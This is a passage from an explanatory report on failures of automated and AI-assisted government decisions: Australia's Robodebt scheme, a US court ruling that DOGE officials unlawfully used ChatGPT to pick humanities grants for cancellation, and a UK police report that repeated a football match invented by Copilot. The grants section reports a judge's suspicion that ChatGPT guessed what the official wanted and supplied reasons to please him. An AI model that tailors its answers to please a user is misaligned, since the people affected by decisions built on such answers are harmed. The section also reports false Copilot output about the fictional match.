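A tribunal decision settled one person's case but, unlike a higher court's judgment, did not create a binding precedent. The head of DSS had a statutory duty to apply policy with "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, and an agreement between the departments required DHS to refer significant rulings to DSS. DHS disagreed with the rulings against averaging, so it recalculated each successful appellant's debt from other evidence and kept using averaging for everyone else. The Commission said that because DHS disagreed with the rulings, it should have referred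 them so that DSS could consider an appeal.

The first tier of the tribunal heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The second tier's decisions were public, so an appeal would have made the issue public, but the departments did not appeal against Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed. A person who received a debt notice in 2018 therefore had little chance of learning that others had already won on the same point. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even the official who ran DHS's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

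The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended in September 2017. The Commission considered whether this was meant to prevent scrutiny and found too little evidence to conclude that it was. Carney said he was pleased in hindsight, because he could now criticise the scheme openly. In 2018 he published his legal argument in a journal, and another tribunal member relied on the article in a ruling that DHS did refer to DSS. DSS then asked a private law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In August 2018 the firm delivered draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. DSS never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

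### The ombudsman, the press and the Senate

The press saw the damage sooner. DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, and by December the media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts. Some had first heard of their debt from a collector. Journalists also reported a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month to explain why averaging gave inaccurate results. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, but kept the averaging. Ministers attacked their critics in the media and insisted that the method wasn't new.

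In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry that covered the scheme's legality. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies but can only make recommendations. The Department of Social Services gave him the favourable 2017 legal opinion and withheld the 2014 one. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that the Department of Human Services had since changed the process.

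The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legal basis in his April 2017 report. DHS employees had considerable input into the report, which concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For more than two years, ministers and officials cited it whenever anyone questioned whether Robodebt was legal. The investigation did more harm than no investigation would have done, because it gave an unlawful scheme an independent endorsement. The Ombudsman raised the legal problem again in 2018, but DHS persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 follow-up report.

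A Senate committee was more critical. After taking evidence from recipients and experts, it recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme until its procedures were fair. The government was free to refuse, and it used the Ombudsman's report to answer the committee. A second Senate inquiry began in 2019 and requested the legal advice on averaging. Ministers refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest. A committee has little practical power to enforce such a request.

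### The court cases and the money

In 2019, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, who had both received debts, applied to the Federal Court for judicial review with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. A court ruling against averaging would have bound the government in every case, so DHS could no longer treat the problem as one person's debt.

It tried to do so anyway. In March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor advised that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt because her income had varied. DHS chose to recalculate her debt to zero and hope that her case would end, rather than defend the method in court. But it also followed a suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income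 over the same period.

The government then settled Amato's case without a judge having to decide a contested argument about averaging, and the court formally declared that averaged data alone could not establish a debt. The lawsuits were effective mainly because they forced the government to get legal advice it could not easily ignore. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts solely on averaged data. The announcement came about five years after DSS's lawyers first gave their warning.

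Recipients started a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it. The government announced refunds, and eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The class action settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. BTW Media puts the settlement fund at A$112 million.

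More people received demands than got refunds. *Robodebt*, a policy page from the Australian Greens political party, puts the number who received demands at 453,000. According to the page, the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme cost the government A$565 million overall. The original budget package, of which Robodebt was the largest part, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Members of the class action had challenged their 2020 settlement, arguing that evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered showed that officials knew the scheme was unlawful.

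### What investigators found about individual officials

The Royal Commission had much stronger powers than the earlier investigators. It obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. But only the government can create a royal commission, and this one began in August 2022, after an election removed the party that introduced Robodebt. The Commission concluded that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

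The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in 2024 not to investigate the six people referred to it. After complaints, its official watchdog found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

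Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that key admissions made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and that the remaining evidence was insufficient. In separate disciplinary proceedings, the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct.

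### What has become law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. First, it recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The commission said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how automated decisions work, and independent experts should be able to examine the "business rules and algorithms". Second, it recommended that the government consider empowering a public body to monitor and audit automated systems for technical faults, fairness and bias.

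Other recommendations addressed the points at which earlier checks had failed:

- Cabinet proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.
- A department that leaves legal advice in draft should record its reasons within three months.
- The tribunal should publish welfare decisions that reach significant legal conclusions.
- Officials should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman.

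The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but not its further call to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents. The government's commitment on automation was weak because the Commission had only asked it to "consider" two proposals. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider them.

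Reforms to older institutions have gone further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal, and it must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications. This would make it harder for a department to hide 431 adverse rulings. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney considers that the reforms protect individuals better and have some untested potential to counter systemic harm, but do little about its structural causes.

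Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation, which ended in January 2025, on a possible framework. The government was still promising to develop one in July 2026, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026).

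A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under Privacy Act amendments discussed in privacy commissioner Kind's *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions* (2026), agencies and many companies will have to disclose certain uses of automation in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, so it can cover AI-informed decisions as well as fully automated ones. But a privacy policy only has to describe the kinds of decisions and information involved. A notice that DHS used tax data to assess overpayments could have met that standard without revealing that the software divided annual income by 26.

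Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to create a mandatory framework for automated decision-making. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. Bills from members outside the government rarely pass in Australia, and OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no vote on this one.

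## How a US court uncovered the use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants

Robodebt's officials largely controlled which documents the Ombudsman saw. A US federal court had stronger powers when it examined the government's cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025. The grants, worth over $100 million, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the court ordered the government to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more. These documents, along with sworn testimony, showed that an official had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

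In May 2025, a group of scholarly associations led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) sued, as did a second group made up of the Authors Guild and individual grant holders. The court joined the two cases. The fullest account is Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026. The opinion harshly criticizes the government, and the case has gone to appeal. But the opinion's account draws heavily on the officials' emails, spreadsheets and testimony, and the government admitted many of the facts.

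### How the NEH normally handles grants

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and set out how it should award money. Panels of experts assess the applications and NEH staff make recommendations. The National Council on the Humanities, which includes 26 private citizens appointed by the president, then reviews them, and the chairperson decides. The chairperson must normally wait for the Council's recommendation, except for some small grants, but need not follow it. Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the agency for about two decades, testified that chairs accepted the recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the expert review.

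The agency rarely cancelled a grant. Wolfson could think of only "a couple" of examples, and the ones he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms. He knew of no case in which a new administration had cancelled a grant because it disagreed with the topic.

Congress also told the NEH to support certain kinds of work, including programmes about "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", and specifically mentioned minority and tribal communities. This instruction made it harder for the government to defend the 2025 grant cancellations.

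### How officials chose the grants to cancel

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities then reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but the review did not cancel any grants.

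On 12 March, the NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created within the Executive Office of the President. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged the scholarly merit of humanities projects.

Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay". He sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels that he later admitted were subjective. He then used ChatGPT to find reasons to cancel grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable".

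For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or the material NEH staff had produced when reviewing them. Cavanaugh said he thought the spreadsheet descriptions were thorough.

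Some of the results were plainly wrong. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explaining that the project showed how the industry had influenced municipal officials. The explanation ended with the tag "#DEI" but had no connection to diversity, equity or inclusion.

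Another grant would have helped the Boston Symphony Orchestra digitise fragile recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI because it involved preserving and sharing "valuable cultural heritage". Almost any archive would meet that standard, yet the grants on the officials' list to keep were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

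McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. This is possible, but the model sometimes answered "No", and the wording of the question alone could explain many of the errors. The phrase "at all" set a very low threshold, and the term it applied to was undefined. A more capable model might well have done badly with the same question.

Someone who read the explanations could have caught the plastics error in seconds. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for classifying it as DEI.

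ChatGPT's answers may have made less difference to the total than the story suggests, because a "No" gave a grant little protection. The officials listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. They had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as related to DEI, so roughly 400 others lost their funding without that label. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible.

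### The acting chairman's signature

McDonald was legally the final decision-maker, and his name was at the bottom of the cancellation letters. ChatGPT had written many of the explanations in the "DEI Rationale" column of the spreadsheets he received, but nobody told him this. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for identifying grants to cancel.

McDonald objected to some of the results. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project if the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before the email, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to make McDonald move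 faster.

DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name as the signature and sent them from an email address outside the NEH. One version, reproduced in the judgment, told grantees that the agency was redirecting its funding "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It also claimed that the grantee had failed to comply with the terms of the grant, although the officials had not checked any individual grantee's compliance. The letter did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT, so a recipient could not learn from it how the officials had chosen the grant for cancellation.

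This failure of human review differs from automation bias. When lawyers showed McDonald some of ChatGPT's explanations, he recognised that they were inadequate or made no sense. He had doubted some of them at the time but could not get the people running the process to act on his doubts. Requiring a human signature did not help because McDonald, whose name was on the letters, did not control the decision.

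McDonald's signature can still mislead people about who decided to cancel the grants. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, says that McDonald cancelled them based on information from subordinates. But McMahon found that his name was a "fig leaf" and that DOGE had made the decisions.

### How the court got the evidence

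In July 2025, before the plaintiffs knew about the use of ChatGPT, the court granted them a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects the parties while a case continues. The order suspended the cancellations and barred the government from giving the money to anyone else. The judge thought the plaintiffs would probably show that the government had targeted the grants for their viewpoints and their association with the previous administration. She was not yet persuaded that DOGE had acted without legal authority.

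The next dispute was over the administrative record. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, courts must review the "whole record". But the agency compiles the record, so it can leave out embarrassing material unless someone notices. All 27 documents the government produced came from the NEH. According to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an online case history from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the plaintiffs alleged that the government had refused to search DOGE's records at all.

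On 18 December 2025 the court rejected the government's position. It held that the whole record includes everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The 27 documents did not show how the grants were selected, who had applied the decision criteria or what information they had reviewed. The court ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery to find the missing material.

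The order rested on an obvious gap in the record. If the government had included a plausible memo explaining how it selected the grants, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker argument for looking beyond the record. Some proposals would require agencies to document their use of AI in the record itself, partly because such a memo could keep that use hidden.

The government kept resisting, claiming that some documents were privileged, and it missed a deadline. On 13 February 2026, Judge McMahon wrote on one of the plaintiffs' requests, "Produce the documents now." The new material described the keyword searches, the use of ChatGPT and DOGE's role. McMahon later concluded that the government had not made a good-faith search at the start and that the court had received false assurances that the first record was complete.

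Depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, provided facts that the documents could not. A spreadsheet could show the prompt and the answers, but not whether Fox had defined DEI or done anything to prevent racial discrimination. He testified that he had done neither. McDonald's testimony established that he had not known about ChatGPT.

Discovery also gave the press material it could not have forced the government to release. The plaintiffs put videos of four depositions on YouTube and, according to the government, shared discovery material with *New York Times* reporters. At the government's request, the judge first ordered the plaintiffs to take the videos down, but on 23 March she allowed them to publish again. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse explains, the videos concerned public officials' conduct in office, and the government had not shown that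 publication would cause a specific and serious injury.

Some evidence was lost because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used the messaging app Signal, and messages had been automatically deleted. The ACLS and its fellow associations asked the court to penalise the government. McMahon criticised the officials' record-keeping but refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

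ChatGPT's answers survived because Fox had copied them into spreadsheets. An official who read the answers on a screen and then typed "cancel" would have left a much weaker record. Using AI unexpectedly produced a written reason for each classification, and hundreds of those reasons referred to race, sex or another characteristic that the Constitution protects. If the two young officials had skimmed the list without AI, they would probably not have written down so much evidence.

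### The grounds of the judgment

The legal case became broader as the evidence came in.

| Claim | Position in July 2025 | Main evidence in the final judgment | Result in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Likely to succeed | DEI labels and rationales; the focus on Biden-era grants | Violation |
| Lack of legal authority | Likely success not yet shown | McDonald's email; DOGE's control of the lists and letters | Violation |
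| Equal protection | Not yet part of the case | Keyword searches; ChatGPT's rationales; Fox's testimony | Violation |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Likely to succeed in part | The same record | Not decided |

When a challenge falls outside the usual statutory procedures, courts seldom strike down government action for lack of legal authority. The plaintiffs had to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers and that they had no other adequate way to obtain review. Congress gave power over NEH grants to the chairperson, not to DOGE. In a case about access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory.

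The government argued that DOGE had only advised McDonald, who testified that he "was the final decider". The judge held that the emails and other evidence contradicted this so clearly that no trial was needed. This part of the ruling did not depend on whether Fox used ChatGPT or read every application himself.

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to penalise private speech because of its viewpoint, but the government has much more freedom when it pays people to deliver its own message. Judge McMahon found that NEH grants pay for private speech, because grantees can copyright their work and the NEH's terms require a statement that the views expressed are not necessarily the agency's. Officials had cancelled the grants because they associated them with DEI or with the Biden administration, and both reasons were unconstitutional.

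ChatGPT's mistakes did not weaken this claim. Courts consider the government's motive, so punishing someone for a view they do not hold can be unlawful. The Boston Symphony Orchestra did not have to prove that old concert tapes expressed an opinion about diversity.

The government's best reply was that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to restrict abortion-related activity in family-planning projects it funded. But Congress had written a limit on abortion funding into that programme. Congress had set no comparable limit on DEI for the NEH and had told the agency to support work on minority cultures. The officials were also taking back grants the NEH had already awarded, rather than setting conditions for new ones.

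The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection almost never allows the federal government to treat people differently because of race. Courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling purpose and a rule narrowly designed to achieve it. The court compared two projects about military veterans. ChatGPT classified discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but answered "No" for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss literature about war. Fox also agreed with ChatGPT's classification of a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, because the film was "focused on a singular race".

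The government denied using protected characteristics to classify grants. It said the cancellations needed only a rational connection to a legitimate goal, such as rewarding merit or reducing waste. McMahon found that they failed even that test, because the officials had not compared the projects' merit.

This part of the judgment may be easier to attack on appeal than the ruling on DOGE's authority. Equal protection cases usually concern how the government treats people because of their own race or sex, but the officials sorted projects by subject, so a white historian could lose a grant for studying Black history. The court treated the subject of the work as enough to make the classification racial, but an appeal court could disagree.

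### "ChatGPT did it"

According to the judgment, the government also suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. Its lawyers said Fox had used the tool only to bring out relevant context in the descriptions and to "inform" the rationales. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this defence on both the free speech and equal protection claims. DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and made relation to DEI the criterion. Fox then pasted the answers word for word into the spreadsheets used to select grants, and he defended several of the answers in his testimony. McMahon wrote that once the government adopts AI classifications in an official action, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the chatbot.

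Even on its own terms, the defence did not remove the government's responsibility. Officials either made the final classifications themselves, using ChatGPT's answers as an intermediate step, or chose to let software classify the grants by simply accepting the answers.

The principle could apply well beyond this case, because it does not depend on how the model works or whether anyone could have predicted its answers. It would also cover an agency that bought a scoring system from a contractor and relied on the scores without understanding them. However, this decision came from one trial court, and other judges need not follow it.

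### What the judgment leaves open

The judgment does not ban AI from grant review. The court objected to what officials were looking for and who was making the decisions, and people reading the files by hand could have broken the same rules. The judge also counted the NEH staff's own DEI ratings as part of the unconstitutional process. If an NEH chairperson used a language model to check whether grantees had filed their financial reports, none of the three objections would apply.

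The court also did not decide whether the method was good enough. The Authors Guild plaintiffs had argued under the Administrative Procedure Act that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious". That claim was the natural way to test whether an agency may rely on a short description, an undefined term and a one-line prompt, but the court did not rule on it because it was unsure it had the power to hear it. Agencies that want to use AI with lawful criteria therefore have little guidance on how careful they must be.

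Those doubts also give the government its strongest argument on appeal. The Tucker Act sends most large contract claims against the United States to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, and the government says that a dispute over a cancelled grant is essentially a contract dispute. Two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 partly supported this view. In the second, Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, concluded that an ordinary federal court probably lacked the power to hear challenges to the grant terminations themselves.

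McMahon found that those rulings did not control her case because they concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act or orders to pay money. Her plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's authority, and the Court of Federal Claims generally cannot cancel a government policy on those grounds. She reasoned that if the government were right, there might be no court to hear these claims. Her reading is plausible, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

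The government also has a reasonable broader point that voters elect presidents partly to change how it spends money. A federal regulation allows agencies to end grants that no longer serve their priorities, "to the extent authorized by law". The court accepted that a new administration may set its own lawful priorities for future grants, and the NEH has continued to do so. In July, the agency announced more than $40 million in grants that reflected the administration's interest in subjects such as the country's founding, according to *NEH announces grants supporting projects aligned with Trump's agenda* (Veltman, 2026).

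The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is now considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

Winning did not automatically get the grantees their money. The headline of the plaintiffs' announcement, ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), suggests more than the court ordered. The government must withdraw the cancellation notices and may not redirect the money on the basis of the unlawful cancellations. But the judgment states that it does not require immediate payment or decide whether any grantee has a contractual right to be paid. Grantees who want a court to order payment may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims.

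On the day of the ruling, 13 months after the letters went out, the judge noted that the plaintiffs were still being deprived of their grants. The NEH had paid one of them, the writer William Goldstein, only $50,000 of his $60,000 grant for a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to work on a book about a temple theft. Her $60,000 grant was cancelled four weeks before it was due to begin.

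## How Parliament and the press exposed an AI error in a football fan ban

In the US grants case, a court forced the government to reveal its use of ChatGPT. In Britain, journalists, members of parliament (MPs) and police inspectors exposed an AI error without a court ruling, but only after the decision had taken full effect. On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa hosted the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. The authorities in Birmingham had barred Maccabi's supporters from the match on safety grounds. West Midlands Police, the local force, had defended the ban with a report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United. That match never took place, and the reference to it came from false output by Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

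The ban dates from 16 October, and the police report that mentioned the invented match dates from the following week. Many accounts nevertheless treat the match as a cause of the ban. The MP Caroline Dinenage told the House of Commons that the decision rested partly on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the error as "behind" the decision. AI may still have influenced the original decision through other false claims, which received less attention.

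### Who made the decision

Birmingham City Council was legally responsible for the decision because it issues the stadium's safety certificate. It took advice from a safety advisory group, where the council, the police, the club and others discuss the risks of an event. The group relied on the police. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise policing and the Home Office, identifies the police's input as the main influence on the decision.

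This arrangement made it easy to disclaim responsibility. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told the MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". In a response quoted in Beyond the Vote's *4th Special Report* (2026), the government later pointed out that safety advisory groups "do not take binding decisions". The council made the final decision, several steps away from the person who had typed a question into Copilot.

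### From the Copilot search to the ban

The police at first planned to let Maccabi's fans attend. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), told MPs in a letter that the result was emailed the same day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics. The silver commander included it in the operational plan, and the intelligence manager repeated it at a meeting of senior officers on 17 September. None of them noticed that it was wrong.

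On 1 October a chief inspector held a video call with Dutch police commanders about a November 2024 match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam, which had led to serious disorder. According to the Home Affairs Committee, Dutch official accounts broadly agree that some Maccabi fans caused the initial trouble and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector turned his handwritten notes into an email eight days later and did not keep the notes. After holding the call and reading official Dutch reports, the force came to oppose admitting the fans.

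The most detailed account of the next three weeks is *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the head of the police inspectorate to the Home Secretary. On 7 October the silver commander briefed the safety advisory group orally. Cooke found that this briefing was not materially inaccurate, apart from another officer's claim about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. Two days later the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. The gold commander, who had overall charge of the operation, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained several false or unbalanced statements about Amsterdam.

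On 16 October the police gave another oral briefing, and the group advised that Maccabi's fans should receive no tickets. Cooke reviewed a recording of the meeting and found that the officers did not mention the West Ham match or repeat the errors in the letter. But he added that the gold and silver commanders would have had the inaccurate information in mind when they decided what to recommend.

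The police had good reason to worry about the match. In early September they received intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed that the risk was real. An honest assessment might have supported restrictions, or even a ban, to protect Maccabi's fans. But the police presented the fans mainly as a threat to others, and that argument depended on the claims about Amsterdam being true.

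Ministers did little before the decision. Home Office officials learned on 8 October that a ban was the likely outcome, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, heard that it was an option. The prime minister called the ban "the wrong decision" only after the group had decided. Mahmood argued that she could not override the police's risk assessment, because British police forces make operational decisions independently of ministers. The Home Affairs Committee thought the government could have respected this principle and still offered money or other help in private.

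### The report of 24 October

After widespread criticism, the gold commander asked for another meeting on 24 October. The chair of the safety advisory group asked the police to put their evidence in writing and said it would be the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". He wanted information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

The police report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. Cooke found that the force had not passed all the information in the report through its intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had taken no part in preparing the report.

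The sentence about West Ham mattered mainly because it replaced information that might have helped Maccabi's fans. It accused no one of anything, so it added little to the case against them. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that the police's football intelligence system held nothing about Maccabi's visits to Britain. The club had played in Britain, but forces had recorded no incidents. Officers could have taken the lack of records as a sign that earlier visits had gone well. Instead, one of them searched Google and the intelligence manager asked Copilot, which produced the claim about a West Ham match.

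The ban remained in place. The false match cannot have caused the original decision, but it was among the material the group had when it reconsidered the ban. Even so, the error may have made no practical difference. Karen Bradley, who chairs the Home Affairs Committee, told the Commons that Maccabi did not take up its tickets in the end, according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026).

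Several people could have challenged the police's evidence before the match. The safety advisory group asked for more evidence but did not test what it received, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The national football policing unit reviewed the force's decision-making and, according to Guildford, supported it. That review is dated 21 October, so it could not have covered the report finished two days later. Guildford still cited the review in the force's defence, much as Australian ministers had cited the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

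John Mann, a member of the House of Lords and independent adviser to the government on antisemitism, had visited Amsterdam and written a report about the disorder. He sent it to the government and the national football policing unit months before the match. He also wrote to the council before it decided, proposing that Maccabi's fans travel by coach under police escort, but said he received no reply. Roberts told MPs that he had left Mann's report out of the risk assessment because he thought the conversation with the Dutch police had superseded it.

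### The *Sunday Times* and the Dutch police

The match went ahead on 6 November without the away fans. Just over two weeks later, the *Sunday Times* reported that the police had used false claims to justify the ban. Someone had leaked the 24 October report, and the newspaper had asked the Dutch police about some details, but they did not recognise parts of the West Midlands account. An MP told the Commons that the Dutch police had called the claims "not true" and "obviously inaccurate", according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv FC*.

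The journalists did not need to know that anyone had used AI. They checked the police's claims with the people who had supposedly supplied them, a method that works equally well on human and machine errors. But the safety advisory group met in private, and without its leaked papers the newspaper would have had no specific claims to put to the Dutch police.

The story quickly led the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), to write to Guildford about the force's intelligence. She later gave the Home Affairs Committee copies of their letters. The story also led Mahmood, on 27 November, to ask the police inspectorate, which was already examining safety advisory groups in general, to look urgently at this match.

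Cooke later qualified the newspaper's story. As far as he could determine, the *Sunday Times* was describing the written report of 24 October, but the group had made its original decision after oral briefings. The report also drew on many sources besides the Dutch police, so it was unsurprising that they did not recognise all of it.

### Questions in Parliament

Mann publicly identified the false match on 1 December, when he gave evidence to the Home Affairs Committee. The transcript, in the committee's *Football Policing* (2025), shows how much his knowledge of football helped. He leads a supporters' group at Leeds United and had attended Maccabi's match against Chelsea in London, where he saw about 3,000 Maccabi fans. He pointed out that if the West Ham match had been real, the obvious step would have been to ask London's Metropolitan Police how the visiting fans had behaved.

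Guildford gave evidence next. He conceded that the reference to West Ham was "completely wrong" and blamed "social media scraping". The MP Paul Kohler suggested that someone had done "an AI search" and pasted in the result. "No, not at all," Guildford replied. He also said the error made no material difference to the report.

Kohler then pressed Guildford on whether he was claiming that the events in Amsterdam had happened or only that the police had received information about them. "I am saying, in effect, both," Guildford answered. Further questioning about what he had done to check revealed that he had mainly spoken to his own officers. He suggested that the Dutch police had changed their account under political pressure. The exchange showed that the chief constable had no independent evidence for his version, though it did not establish what had happened in Amsterdam.

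The Home Affairs Committee wrote to the force for more information and recalled Guildford on 6 January 2026. In the committee's second transcript, *Football Policing* (2026), he is more definite, telling the MPs, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence system and had "basically googled" the last match. Bradley asked whether this meant Google's AI function, and Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable sitting beside him, also said that "AI was not used".

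"We do not use AI" was wrong as a general statement. In answer to a freedom of information request in December 2025, West Midlands Police had disclosed that it was using four machine learning models. Guildford may have meant only that officers did not use AI to research football matches. Even a list of the force's official AI projects would not have revealed the Copilot search, because the force had not authorised staff to use Copilot. Transparency registers have the same weakness, since they can cover systems an organisation has approved but not a chatbot that an employee opens on their own initiative.

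Guildford learned the truth on 9 January and wrote to the Home Affairs Committee three days later to correct his evidence. According to the Spectator's columnist Steerpike, he offered a "profound apology" and said that his belief in the Google explanation had been "honestly held". That belief had some basis, since an officer had also done a Google search. The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because his staff had not told him about Copilot. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him directly about AI on 1 December, and others in the force knew the answer by 6 January.

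Parliamentary questions alone could not have exposed the Copilot search, because the man answering them did not know about it. But they produced a clear public denial that other evidence could disprove, and they gave people inside the force a reason to investigate the origin of one sentence in an eight- or nine-page report.

### What the inspectors found

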